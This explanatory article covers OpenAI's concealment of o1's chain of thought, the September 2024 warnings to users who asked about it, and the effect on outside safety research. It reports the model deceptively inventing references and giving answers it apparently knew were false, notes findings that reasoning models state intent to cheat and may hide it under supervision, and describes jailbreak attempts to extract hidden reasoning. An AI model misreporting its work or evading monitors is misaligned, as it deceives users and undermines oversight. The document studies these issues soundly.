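# OpenAI's warnings to users who tried to see o1's hidden reasoning

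## What o1 concealed, and the rules in force at its release

OpenAI introduced its o1 series of large language models on 12 September 2024, releasing o1-preview, an early version of the full model, and o1-mini, a faster version that is strongest at programming. Both models write out long reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI chose to hide this text from its customers. Within a day, the company sent policy warnings to some users who had asked about the hidden text. The dispute that followed was about OpenAI's reasons for hiding it and what the company's rules prohibited at the time.

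### Writing before answering

Users had known for a while that a language model does better on hard problems if the prompt tells it to think step by step. Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, a developer's write-up from release day, dates the trick to a May 2022 paper. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes to itself on the way to an answer. The raw chain of thought, which users also call the reasoning trace, is that text before any summary or filter.

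OpenAI trained o1 to do this without being prompted. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a reward signal marks the better attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind them more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced the models, o1 learned in this way to catch its mistakes, split difficult steps into easier ones and change its approach when one was failing. OpenAI reported that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time spent on the chain of thought for each question. It did not describe in the post exactly what it rewarded.

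The gains were large. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt at each, and o1-preview solved 44.6%. The full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74.4%.

### What reached the user

People who used o1-preview in ChatGPT saw a reasoning summary, a shorter, model-written account of the chain of thought, instead of the original. Willison repeats an example from Ethan Mollick, who had early access and gave the model a crossword. One of the visible notes read "Considering “CONS” instead of “LIES” for 1 Across". Such notes show roughly what the model was trying, but readers cannot tell what the summarizer dropped.

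OpenAI left some material out of the summaries deliberately. In the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the release, OpenAI (2024) said it had trained the summarizer to exclude disallowed content. It then ran its standard set of harmful requests and found that the summary contained forbidden material when the answer did not in 0.06% of responses. The test shows that the summaries rarely added anything harmful, but it did not measure how closely they followed the hidden reasoning, which is what somebody studying the model would want to know.

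Developers who reached the models through the API, which let their own programs send requests, saw less. The hidden chain of thought was made up of reasoning tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI charged for these tokens as output but did not send the text, so a developer could pay for thousands of unseen words to get a short answer. At first, as Willison noted from the documentation, only accounts that had spent at least $1,000 on the API qualified for access. OpenAI advised developers to set aside around 25,000 reasoning tokens for prompts that benefit from them, and it raised the output limit to 32,768 tokens for o1-preview, twice GPT-4o's limit.

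Willison, who builds software on these models, objected that day, calling it "a big step backwards" that he could run a complex prompt and have key details of its evaluation hidden from him.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI gave its reasons in the announcement, in two paragraphs headed "Hiding the Chains of Thought". The first was that if the chain of thought is a faithful and readable record of how the model arrives at its answer, the company can monitor it, for example for signs that the model is manipulating the user. This works only while the record shows the model's actual reasoning. If OpenAI had penalised o1 in training whenever its chain of thought contained something against company policy, the model might have stopped forming bad plans, or it might only have stopped writing them down, and a monitor that reads the text could not tell which. OpenAI therefore said that it "cannot train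 any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought".

An "unaligned" chain of thought, roughly one not shaped to follow OpenAI's rules and values, may well contain things the company would not let ChatGPT tell a customer. OpenAI wrote that it did not want "to make an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users".

OpenAI argues against publishing the reasoning because it is unwilling to show customers unaligned text. The need for monitoring does not by itself require secrecy, since a company could leave the text untrained, read it and also publish it.

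OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage among the factors it had weighed, but explained neither. Willison took competitive advantage to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. Training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities is called distillation. His reading seems the natural one, since OpenAI's contracts already forbade using its outputs to build competing models. OpenAI did not rank the factors, so how much each one counted is unknown.

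Earlier in the same post, under "Safety", OpenAI reported good results from "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought". This is hard to reconcile with its claim that it cannot train policy compliance onto the chain of thought. Perhaps the company taught the model to reason about its rules but did not grade the reasoning itself, or perhaps the ban on such training was a plan for later models. OpenAI did not clarify this in the post.

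OpenAI was also unsure whether the text could be trusted. Its case for monitoring opens with "Assuming it is faithful and legible", and in the system card it called the question open and added that chains of thought may be neither legible nor faithful "in the future or even now". In one early trial, its researchers prompted GPT-4o to look for deception in o1-preview's chains of thought and answers. This monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal dataset, and the researchers then ran it on roughly 100,000 responses to synthetic prompts. It flagged 0.79% of them. In nearly half of the flagged cases (0.38% of all responses), the model gave a false answer although its chain of thought held some evidence that it "knew" the answer was false. OpenAI called the monitor rudimentary, so rates this small are only rough estimates, but the trial did show that the hidden text can contain information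 that the answer lacks.

In one example OpenAI published, about brownie recipes, a user asked o1-preview for more references. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it could not retrieve real web addresses and "should format plausible ones". It then gave a dozen references, none of which existed, without warning the user.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the chain of thought "has disadvantages", without naming them. It hoped to make up for them in part by teaching the model to include any useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer, and it also gave users a summary. For the person who wanted brownie recipes, the most useful idea in the chain of thought was that the links were invented, and the answer left that out. Such failures were rare in OpenAI's sample, but a user who met one could not discover it from the answer alone.

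### The usage policies of January 2024

OpenAI's usage policies set out what customers may do with its services, and they applied to both ChatGPT users and API developers. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists a revision on 10 January 2024 and the next on 29 January 2025, so the January 2024 text was in force when o1 came out. Bai (2024) described that revision in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. In Bai's account, OpenAI had sorted its prohibitions into three lists, and the "Universal" list gathered the restrictions already in place.

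OpenAI's policies told customers not to "circumvent safeguards or safety mitigations" in its services, according to the copy that the website WiredWhite carried in July 2024. The rule made exceptions for people whom OpenAI supported, such as members of its Red Teaming Network, and for research that followed the company's policy on sharing and publication. OpenAI could suspend or terminate the account of anyone who broke its policies.

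Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others exploit them. According to OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* page, the company chose the members, paid them for their time and had them work under a non-disclosure agreement. An outsider who became curious about o1 on release day could not use this exception.

The research exception was wider, at least on paper. OpenAI wrote in its *Sharing & publication policy* that outsiders should be able to judge its research and products, and it welcomed publications about weaknesses and safety problems. It asked researchers to report security issues at once through its disclosure programme, and it reserved the right to "take appropriate actions to protect our users" where a publication concerned security or misuse. It hoped to see research on red-teaming and interpretability, the study of how models work inside, among other topics. These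 passages appear in a July 2026 copy of the policy and in an older copy from when OpenAI still reviewed applications before launch, so they were probably in force in September 2024 too.

The exception for research had two limitations. OpenAI welcomed publications "related to the OpenAI API", but most people who used o1-preview in its first days presumably did so in ChatGPT. The exception also didn't specify how a researcher could establish that a prompt was research before an automated system or a member of staff acted on the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024 by Percy Liang, Arvind Narayanan, Peter Henderson and colleagues, had already argued that AI companies' terms and enforcement discouraged good-faith safety testing, and that some researchers feared suspension or legal action for doing it or for publishing the results. It also argued that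 the companies' researcher access programmes were an inadequate substitute for independent access.

### Reverse engineering and competing models

Besides the usage policies, every customer accepted a contract, which depended on how they accessed the model. As OpenAI announced in *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates*, new Terms of Use for individuals took effect on 31 January 2024, and API and ChatGPT Enterprise customers moved to separate Business Terms. The Terms of Use (OpenAI, 2024) required individuals to comply with the usage policies and the sharing policy, so violating either policy also breached the contract.

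Under OpenAI's Terms of Use, a user may not "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", where "Output" means what the service returns to the user. The developer blog I Like Kill Nerds quoted this ban in *OpenAI's API December 2023 Terms of Use Update* (2023), when OpenAI first published the new terms.

The terms in force before and after September 2024 are the best guide to whether OpenAI banned reverse engineering when it released o1. OpenAI (2023) banned it in its terms of 14 March 2023. In the version effective 11 December 2024, three months after o1's release, OpenAI (2024) prohibited attempts to "reverse engineer, decompile or discover" its source code or the underlying components of its services, and it counted its models, algorithms and systems among these. The ban was evidently continuous, though its exact wording in September may have differed. The December version also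 banned bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", but the usage policies are firmer evidence of the rule on bypassing safeguards in September.

The terms for API developers were more specific. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated 14 November 2023, forbade "model extraction or stealing attacks" and any other attempt to discover the underlying components of its systems. A later copy of OpenAI's *Business terms* has the same clause word for word. Developers also could not use Output to build competing AI models, but they could use it to train tools that sort or classify data, as long as they did not distribute those tools, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service.

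OpenAI could suspend API customers for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, but it promised to make reasonable efforts to warn them first and give them a chance to fix the problem. The contract protected both sides from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who broke these restrictions lost that protection. OpenAI could also ask a court to stop abuse of its services, although most other disputes had to go to arbitration.

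The Business Terms give customers ownership of the Output they receive. OpenAI billed reasoning tokens as output, but the customer never received them, so on a plain reading a developer paid for the hidden text without owning it.

None of the clauses quoted here mentions a chain of thought. To treat a question about o1's reasoning as a violation, OpenAI had to count either the concealment as a safeguard or the hidden text as an underlying component of its service. The ban on competing models would apply only if someone then trained a model with what they had obtained.

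## The warning emails of September 2024

OpenAI treated the hiding of o1's reasoning as a safeguard. It emailed some users who had asked about the hidden text, or had only mentioned it, and warned that they could lose access to the model. The email accused them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards", a phrase close to the wording of OpenAI's usage policies. Other users saw only a short notice inside ChatGPT. Journalists often treated the email and the notice as the same thing, although only the email contained a threat. Most of what outsiders know about either comes from users' screenshots and posts on X and OpenAI's forum.

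### From release day to the press reports

On Thursday 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview "for immediate use in ChatGPT". According to posters in *New reasoning models*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, the paid Plus plan initially allowed 30 messages a week to o1-preview and 50 to o1-mini. Some subscribers used part of this allowance to try to see the raw chain of thought. They began right after the announcement, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*. Their methods were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its restrictions, and prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into text that the model processes.

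The warnings came quickly. On Friday 13 September, an X user called thebes reported getting "the scary letter" whenever they used the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt. *halt this activity not so open openai* (2024), a blog's copy of a PC Gamer article, gives the date. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla posted that he had received an email "yesterday after all my jailbreaks" but had been too absorbed in red-teaming to notice it. 80 Level quotes his post without a date, so it is unclear which of the two heard from OpenAI first.

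Over the following days, users compared experiences in the forum thread. The posts have no visible dates, but one user said their limit would reset in five days, on 21 September, and another counted six days to the 23rd, so they wrote on about 16 and 17 September. Around then, or shortly after, other users began testing and comparing prompts to find out what o1-preview would accept.

Ars Technica reported on the warnings, and PC Gamer, Futurism and 80 Level followed, citing its report and many of the same posts. On 19 September the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a protest. Business Insider's article is timestamped 2:58 a.m. on 20 September, Indian time, which was still 19 September in the United States.

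### The notice and the email

Users who triggered the filter in ChatGPT saw a notice that read "Your request was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy" and asked them to "try again with a different prompt". OpenAI did not name a rule or mention any consequence in the notice. Forum users got the same text after asking a music theory question and while programming a game, neither of which had any obvious connection with o1's reasoning, so a screenshot of the notice shows that a filter reacted but not which one.

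The email was much harsher. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, in Futurism, reported that OpenAI accused users of circumventing safeguards ("Strawberry" was OpenAI's code name for the model). PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* quotes the email most fully. OpenAI told recipients to "halt this activity" and keep to its Terms of Use and usage policies, and warned that "additional violations" could lead to "loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". By writing "additional", OpenAI treated the first violation as established, whereas the notice had called it only possible.

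The passages of the email that the press quoted threatened only the loss of access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", which was OpenAI's internal name for o1, according to 80 Level. Business Insider told readers that they risked "a ban from ChatGPT", which OpenAI's policies allowed but the quoted passages did not threaten. Losing o1 alone would still have hurt subscribers, most of whom could not have switched to the API, where OpenAI had so far offered o1 only to developers who had already spent heavily.

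The quoted passages do not identify the prompt that led to the warning. Recipients had to guess from what they had recently typed, so every report of what triggered an email relies on their guesses.

They do not mention an appeal either. One forum user told a poster with a flagged prompt to report a false flag through the support chat on OpenAI's help site, and another suggested checking for an email about appeals. When the user with the music theory question asked whether to contact OpenAI, a third poster advised being patient instead. At least one person used the support chat and believed it had worked.

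### The named users

The press named five people who had received a warning of some kind.

| User | What the user had typed | What OpenAI sent |
|---|---|---|
| thebes | The words "reasoning trace" | Email |
| Riley Goodside | An instruction to o1-mini not to reveal anything about its "reasoning trace" | Notice in ChatGPT |
| Lukas Bogacz | A mention of the reasoning trace | Unclear: 80 Level reports only a flag |
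| Dyusha Gritsevskiy | The words "internal reasoning" | Email, according to 80 Level |
| Marco Figueroa | Jailbreak tests | Email |

Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) describes a screenshot from Riley Goodside, then a prompt engineer at Scale AI, in which ChatGPT warned him after he told o1-mini not to "tell me anything about your reasoning trace". His job makes the prompt look like a deliberate test. The article says he violated the terms of service, while PC Gamer describes an in-chat policy warning, which fits the notice that forum users copied. Neither outlet reports that he also received the email.

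80 Level reports that Gritsevskiy received the email just for including the words "internal reasoning" in a prompt. The article may be wrong about the email, because it does not carefully distinguish the two messages and presents the flags on Goodside's and Bogacz's accounts as confirmation of what thebes had said about a letter.

Figueroa's case was different because he had been attacking the model on purpose. The charge of circumventing safeguards fitted what he had done, but he objected that he had done it for research. He wrote that he was now "on the get banned list". 80 Level does not report what he was trying to obtain with his jailbreaks, so the warning he received may have been unrelated to the hidden reasoning.

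Press reports name three people who received the email over words about reasoning, and Bogacz may have been a fourth. Landymore mentions other users who blamed the word "reasoning" on its own, but does not name them. The forum thread adds a handful of anonymous cases. No source gives a total, and OpenAI may have emailed many more people who never posted about it.

### What the filter reacted to

If thebes was right that any prompt containing "reasoning trace" drew a warning, the user's intent did not matter much. Goodside's case is stronger evidence of this. He had asked the model not to discuss its reasoning, which was what OpenAI wanted, and the filter stopped him anyway. PC Gamer called this "pretty concrete evidence" that some phrases were banned regardless of context.

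The evidence shows that the filter failed to take account of what Goodside was asking for, but not that OpenAI kept a list of forbidden phrases. OpenAI could also have used a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, to detect requests about hidden reasoning. Such a system reacts to the subject of a prompt and can easily miss the "don't" in "don't tell me about your reasoning trace".

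The best evidence for a classifier comes from the forum. One user asked ChatGPT to both host and play Wumpus World, a puzzle from a standard AI textbook in which a player explores a cave and infers where the dangers are. The user ended the prompt with "Show your thought process before choosing a move". ChatGPT flagged the prompt when o1-preview was selected but accepted it with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that does not write hidden reasoning.

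Further down the thread, *New reasoning models* records that the user then removed the last sentence and tried again, and both o1-preview and GPT-4o accepted the prompt. The user also reported that GPT-4o had accepted a similar prompt that did ask for the thought process.

This is a better test than any single screenshot because the user varied one sentence and one model at a time. The request to show the thinking evidently triggered the filter, and only with o1. The prompt contained neither "reasoning trace" nor "reasoning", so a list of those two terms could not have caught it. OpenAI could have listed "thought process" too, but another poster reported that o1 rejected direct questions about how it reasoned "over and over in any variation". That poster was using the API, where blocked prompts came back as errors. A filter that catches so many phrasings was probably judging the topic rather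 than looking for listed words. But the user published only one result for each combination, and a probabilistic filter might have given a different result on a second attempt.

A classifier would also explain why users reported different triggers. It scores the whole prompt, so the same word can pass in one sentence and be flagged in another, and flagged users would naturally blame the most suspicious word. If the word "reasoning" alone had triggered warnings, many ordinary requests to explain the reasoning behind an answer would have been flagged too, and there would probably have been far more complaints.

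The forum poster whose API questions were rejected suggested two places where the check might have happened. OpenAI might have run a separate moderation system, trained on prompts from people who wanted the reasoning, or o1 itself might have refused, based on a broad reading of OpenAI's rules against reverse engineering. The separate system seems more likely, because users saw the same stock notice each time rather than a refusal in the model's own words, and OpenAI needed some record of flagged requests to send the emails. But a refusal by the model could also have triggered a stock notice, so the wording is not conclusive.

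The Wumpus World user suggested another explanation, that o1 had produced something forbidden in its hidden reasoning. If so, the filter was checking the model's text as well as the user's, which would help explain the flags on innocent prompts. A user programming a game in which animals hunt each other worked without trouble for some time before the notice appeared "out of the blue". The music theory conversation was also going well until the user pasted in a large piece of C++ code. In both cases the model had written a lot of text that the user never saw, and any of it could have set off a filter.

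There are simpler explanations. One reply in the thread guessed that the hunting game had set off a check for violence, which would involve a different filter. The pasted code might have contained a suspicious phrase, or the filter might have been wrong. But one poster said that the API could spend a minute on a question before rejecting it, which would fit a check on the model's output. Neither that report nor the two innocent conversations is much evidence on its own.

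The screenshots show the prompt and the warning but not the rest of the account's history, and several of the people who posted them regularly probed models. OpenAI may have set a lower threshold for accounts it had already flagged. Goodside might have sent blunter questions before the polite request he published, and that request may have been caught because of them. The Wumpus World comparison is less open to this objection because the user presumably ran both versions from the same account, with nearly the same history each time.

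It is also unclear how a flag led to an email. One forum poster wrote that ChatGPT first blocks the attempt, and that a user who continues "may receive a email threatening to ban." Figueroa's email, which followed a series of jailbreaks, fits that account. Thebes said that any mention of the phrase brought a letter, which suggests a lower threshold, though thebes may have had earlier flags and not thought them relevant.

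Jacob Fox, who wrote the PC Gamer article and had once worked on training such models, reminded readers that many people inside AI companies can read conversations when they have a reason to. Nobody showed that an employee had read any of the flagged chats before OpenAI sent its emails. The first warnings came quickly, and a request for silence drew one, which suggests that the process was mostly automated.

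### Whether anyone lost access

No source names a user who lost access to o1 during these days for asking about its reasoning. The closest case is the user with the hunting game, who wrote in the forum that OpenAI had "banned me for a week from usage" just after the notice appeared.

The user had asked o1 to write thousands of lines of code and suspected the weekly message limit, which does explain most of what happened. Another forum member used up the allowance in a day while building a drone simulator and was locked out for a week without being flagged. A reply to the game's developer called the notice "just a warning that it triggered something" and said o1's moderation settings were rather sensitive at the time. Nothing identifies the person who replied as an OpenAI employee.

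The developer then contacted support and later reported that staff had apparently looked at the conversation, cleared the false flag and "unbanned" the account. If so, the flag may have restricted the account after all. The timing is not conclusive, because OpenAI may have raised the weekly message limit in the meantime, which would also have let the developer back in. A later post in the thread gave the limit as 50 messages. The game had nothing to do with o1's hidden reasoning, so the case is weak evidence about the threat in the emails.

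OpenAI may have meant its threat even though no bans are known. It had threatened to act on further violations, and warned users had little time to commit any within a week. Some recipients may also have stopped asking about the hidden reasoning.

### The press and OpenAI's silence

Most of the coverage was hostile. PC Gamer's headline described OpenAI as going "full mob boss", and Landymore took the warnings as proof that the company had long ago abandoned its original commitment to open source. Fox was milder in the body of his article, where he wished the filter took more account of context but supposed that OpenAI found it "better to be safe than sorry".

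In *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* (2024), the Center for AI Policy accepted that hiding the chain of thought was "defensible as a default setting", since the unfiltered text might disturb someone who came across it by accident. But it argued that a person who asks to see the text should bear the responsibility for reading it, and that OpenAI should at most show a warning and require a signed waiver.

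A waiver would deal fairly well with one of OpenAI's reasons for secrecy, its unwillingness to show customers unaligned text. It would not protect OpenAI's competitive advantage, because a rival could sign the waiver and train a model on the reasoning. The Center for AI Policy did not discuss this in its statement. It also reported no new cases, and it relied on Ars Technica for the claim that OpenAI had threatened people who merely mentioned the model's reasoning.

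Business Insider asked OpenAI for comment and got no immediate reply. None of these reports includes a company statement about the warnings. The reporters instead quoted the release announcement, in which OpenAI had explained why it hid the chain of thought. That explanation did not cover why a request to keep the reasoning private should draw a warning, or whether the filter had flagged Goodside by mistake.

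## What the warnings meant for researchers outside OpenAI

Researchers outside OpenAI had no official list of the questions that could lead to them losing access to o1, but the known cases suggest that it was risky to ask how the model had reached an answer and generally safe to test the answer itself.

### Risky and safe ways to study o1

The simplest way to study a model's reasoning is to give it a problem, ask it to explain its steps and look for the one that went wrong. Many prompts that researchers wrote for older models already include such a request. ChatGPT flagged a request of this kind from the forum user who played Wumpus World with o1-preview. Somebody who ran old test questions on o1 could have had prompts flagged without any interest in the hidden text.

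A more careful study compares the model's account with its behaviour. The researcher plants a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and checks whether the model switches to B. If it does, the researcher asks why. If the model followed the hint but gives other grounds for its choice, its account is unfaithful, and the researcher can count how often this happens. Outside checks like this would have been useful because OpenAI itself was unsure whether o1's chain of thought was faithful. But asking why the model switched means asking about its reasoning, which is what the filter reacted to. In ChatGPT the researcher could read the reasoning summary instead, but a summary that omits the hint proves little, because the summarizer may have dropped it.

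Researchers who wanted to red-team the concealment faced the greatest risk. They might want to know whether the hidden text leaked into answers or contained material the model refused to put in them. OpenAI had checked its summaries for forbidden content, but outside researchers could not do the same for the raw chain of thought without first extracting it.

Nobody reported trouble over testing only the model's answers, apart from occasional false alarms such as the flagged question about music theory. On release day Willison publicly asked for prompts that GPT-4o failed and o1-preview got right. One of his favourites was to ask the model how many words its response contained, and it correctly answered, "There are seven words in this sentence." Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on the models, encouraged the search. He said it was hard to find prompts where GPT-4o failed, o1 did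 well and he could grade the answer, and that everyone needed to find harder ones.

Developers could also study the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI billed them for. The count shows how much the model wrote before answering, but not what it wrote. A researcher could use it to measure whether harder problems made the model write more, or whether one wording of a question cost more than another.

These safe methods can show that an answer is wrong, but not whether the model had evidence that it was wrong. Checking o1-preview's brownie links would have shown that they were dead, but seeing the plan to make them up required access to the chain of thought.

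OpenAI had invited a few outsiders to test the model before release. The Center for AI Policy wrote that these third-party evaluators could see the chain of thought, although the passages it quoted from the system card do not establish this. It also pointed out that METR, which measures what models can do without human help, could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' abilities in the time it had access to them. Apollo Research, which looks for deception, believed that o1-preview could not scheme in a way that led to catastrophe, but said that current tests could not definitively rule this out. The Center for AI Policy blamed OpenAI for giving both groups too little time and access. That criticism fits METR's statement better than Apollo's, which concerned the design of the tests. The invited testers had not settled the questions that other outside researchers were now afraid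 to investigate.

### What each reason supports

Hiding the chain of thought and threatening people who ask about it are separate decisions. If a filter blocks a prompt, the reasoning stays hidden whether or not OpenAI also emails a warning. The threat adds protection only against people who keep trying, because a model's responses vary and a prompt that fails nine times may work on the tenth.

OpenAI's wish to monitor the model is not a reason to warn users. A user who asks about the chain of thought, or even obtains some of it, does not change how OpenAI trains the model or prevent OpenAI from reading the same text.

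OpenAI's reluctance to show customers unaligned text supports hiding the reasoning by default and acting against people who extract it to get at dangerous content. It does not support acting against someone who merely mentions the reasoning, since that person has neither seen anything harmful nor tried to.

User experience is the weakest reason of all. Presumably most people do not want to read pages of untidy working before they get an answer. That would justify showing a short summary with an option to see the rest, but not threatening the minority who want to see more.

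Competitive advantage supports both decisions. A rival that wanted o1's reasoning as training data would have to extract it in quantity, and the risk of losing its accounts would raise its costs. OpenAI also could not tell from a single prompt whether a rival or a student had typed it, so it had a motive to warn people early and widely. Competitive advantage explains less well the warning to Riley Goodside, who had told o1-mini not to reveal its reasoning, because that request would not help a competitor extract it.

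### The defence of OpenAI and its limits

The best defence of OpenAI is that hiding the reasoning was itself a safeguard, so the email accurately described attempts to extract it as circumventing safeguards.

Because o1's raw reasoning is unfiltered, it may contain part of the dangerous material a user asked for even when the model refuses the request. A user who obtained that text would have got round the refusal, as with any other jailbreak.

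The other argument is that if everyone could read the chain of thought, users would sooner or later post screenshots of something offensive or alarming in it, and OpenAI would come under pressure to train the model to stop writing such things. The company could refuse, but with so many customers it might not hold out for long. OpenAI researchers later found that reasoning models often state plainly in the chain of thought that they intend to cheat on a task, and that a second model can flag this. They also warned that strong supervision of the chain of thought can teach models to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave. If publication leads to that kind of training, then keeping the text from users protects OpenAI's ability to catch a deceptive model.

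OpenAI came close to this second argument in its announcement but did not make it. The argument is serious, and it shows a weakness in the waiver the Center for AI Policy had suggested, because someone who signs a waiver can still post screenshots. But the pressure does harm only if OpenAI yields to it. OpenAI had also published, in its own system card, o1-preview's plan to invent web addresses, so it did not treat every disclosure as a threat to monitoring.

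Both arguments apply to people who extract the hidden text or persistently try to, but not to Goodside or to thebes, who reported getting the email for using two words. To extend the arguments to them, OpenAI would have to argue that only a broad filter was workable and that it had to accept some false alarms. That could excuse blocking a prompt, but it is a poor excuse for threatening to withdraw access.

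Critics offered the simpler explanation that OpenAI was protecting a commercial secret. Landymore noted that the company had openly listed competitive advantage among its reasons, and PC Gamer was not surprised that a partly commercial company would hide its trade secrets.

The filter's behaviour supports them to some extent. Wumpus World is a harmless puzzle, and o1's reasoning about it was unlikely to endanger or upset anybody. If OpenAI had mainly feared dangerous text, it could have filtered for dangerous subjects. But a rival would want step-by-step reasoning about ordinary puzzles to train a model, so a company guarding that reasoning would block requests for it on any subject. Public pressure also gives OpenAI some reason to hide harmless reasoning, so the filter's breadth does not refute that explanation. However, the pressure would come from embarrassing passages, which puzzles seldom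 produce.

The email's wording suggests a safety motive, since it accused recipients of circumventing safeguards. OpenAI's terms separately prohibited reverse engineering and building competing models, but the quoted passages mention neither. OpenAI may have been concerned about safety, or it may have cited the rule on safeguards because that was the easiest one to use in an automated email. Citing it did not require OpenAI to show what the user meant to do with the text.

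Competitive advantage best explains the enforcement, because only it would give OpenAI a reason to deter harmless questions as well as harmful ones. This is an inference, but if it is right, OpenAI accused people of a safety violation for getting too close to a trade secret. OpenAI could defend warning someone who repeatedly tried to expose the hidden reasoning, since its rules prohibited that, but none of the reasons it had given justified warning someone for using a phrase.

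### Willison's objection

When Willison wrote that he was "not at all happy about this policy decision", he was objecting to OpenAI's choice to hide the reasoning tokens, not to the warnings. He published his notes on 12 September, before anyone is known to have reported a warning email. Landymore later quoted the sentence in an article about threatened bans, right after a remark on the difficulties of red-teamers, so a reader could easily take it as a response to the threats.

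As a developer, Willison needed to find out why a model fails. If a program sends o1-preview a long prompt with several conditions and the answer ignores one, the model may have misread the condition, considered and rejected it, or lost track of it halfway through. Each of these calls for a different change to the prompt. The reasoning would often show which one happened. Without it, a developer has to change the prompt and try again, paying for more unseen tokens on every attempt. Willison wrote that for someone in his position "interpretability and transparency are everything".

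The warnings made his problem worse, because the natural substitute for reading the chain of thought is to ask the model to explain itself in its answer, and that kind of request could set off the filter. Protecting researchers from punishment would not have met his objection, though, because he wanted to see the text and would still have had no access to it.

### Figueroa and the safe harbor

80 Level reported that Marco Figueroa objected to the warning because he had made his jailbreaks for research. OpenAI had promised some protection for research. Its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, included a safe harbor, a promise not to punish or sue people who test a system in good faith under stated rules.

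OpenAI (2023) launched the bounty in April 2023 with Bugcrowd, a company that runs such schemes, and offered between $200 and $20,000 per finding. It paid for security flaws, not for bad behaviour by the model. TechTarget quoted a rule that issues with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope" unless they had a directly verifiable security impact on a service that the bounty covered. A copy of the rules from November 2025 contains the same sentence, so it almost certainly applied in September 2024. The excluded examples include jailbreaks and getting the model to "say bad things to you". OpenAI explained that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly, and often require substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form.

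A jailbreak that made o1 reveal its reasoning would therefore have earned Figueroa nothing, except perhaps under a clause that allows rewards "in some very limited cases" for academic research on model safety and related concerns. But in the same passage of the bounty rules, OpenAI promises safe harbor for "model issues research" that complies with its policy, even if it pays no reward. It also states that this policy takes precedence over any other agreement that conflicts with it. On that wording, a researcher who followed the rules should have been protected by the safe harbor despite the ban on circumventing safeguards.

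The promise was probably in force in some form when Figueroa got his email. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and then, in late January 2024, extended its safe harbor to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". It adds that the scope of the protected activities was still somewhat ambiguous.

The conditions in the November 2025 copy require testers to keep to systems that are in scope, but jailbreaks are out of scope, so OpenAI could say that jailbreaking itself breaks the rules. This reading would leave the promise to protect model issues research with almost no effect, which suggests that OpenAI did not intend it. Testers must also report what they find promptly and keep it confidential until OpenAI allows its release, which it aims to do within 90 days. It is not known whether Figueroa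 had reported his jailbreaks.

OpenAI also bars testers from accessing its confidential data. If a flaw exposes such data, they must stop, report it at once and delete their copies. OpenAI did not say whether the raw chain of thought was confidential data. If it was, a tester who extracted any of it had to end the experiment there.

Even full safe harbor protection might not have prevented the email. A safe harbor usually protects a researcher from legal action, and the 2024 proposal "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" stressed that legal safe harbors do not prevent account suspensions. OpenAI had threatened Figueroa with losing o1, not with a lawsuit. The company had promised to protect research like his, so he had good reason to expect better treatment, but its bounty rules do not clearly forbid what it did.

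### Whether anyone abandoned research

Neither the press coverage of September 2024 nor the later proposals for protecting researchers name anyone who dropped a study of o1 because of the warnings. Forum users kept testing what the filter would accept after hearing about the emails.

Evidence that such enforcement discourages research predates o1. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* drew on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. It also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Researchers used the same accounts for their other work, so they worried about losing them, and many waited to see what happened to the first people who tried something. If that is right, a few widely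 shared screenshots could have deterred more people than OpenAI emailed.

The authors called their sample imperfect because it left out people who had decided against doing safety research at all. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for security testers and AI red-teamers, also had to rely on indirect evidence. In August 2024 it told the US Copyright Office that the many signatures on a letter calling for such protection showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatures show that people were worried, but they don't establish whether anyone stopped working.

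Researchers rarely announce that they have decided against a study, so the lack of named cases is only weak evidence that no research was lost. As the 2024 paper pointed out, researchers who were worried about their accounts could instead test open-weight models, which anyone can download and attack on their own computer. This was little help with o1 in September 2024. Willison expected developers of open-weight models to start replicating its approach, but that was still a forecast.

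### Proposals to protect outside testing

Six months before the warnings, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. The legal commitment was not to sue or threaten researchers who follow a company's disclosure rules, and to waive any terms of use that forbid their research. The technical commitment was to make reasonable efforts not to penalise those researchers' accounts, to offer a transparent appeal against suspensions, and to restore wrongly penalised accounts.

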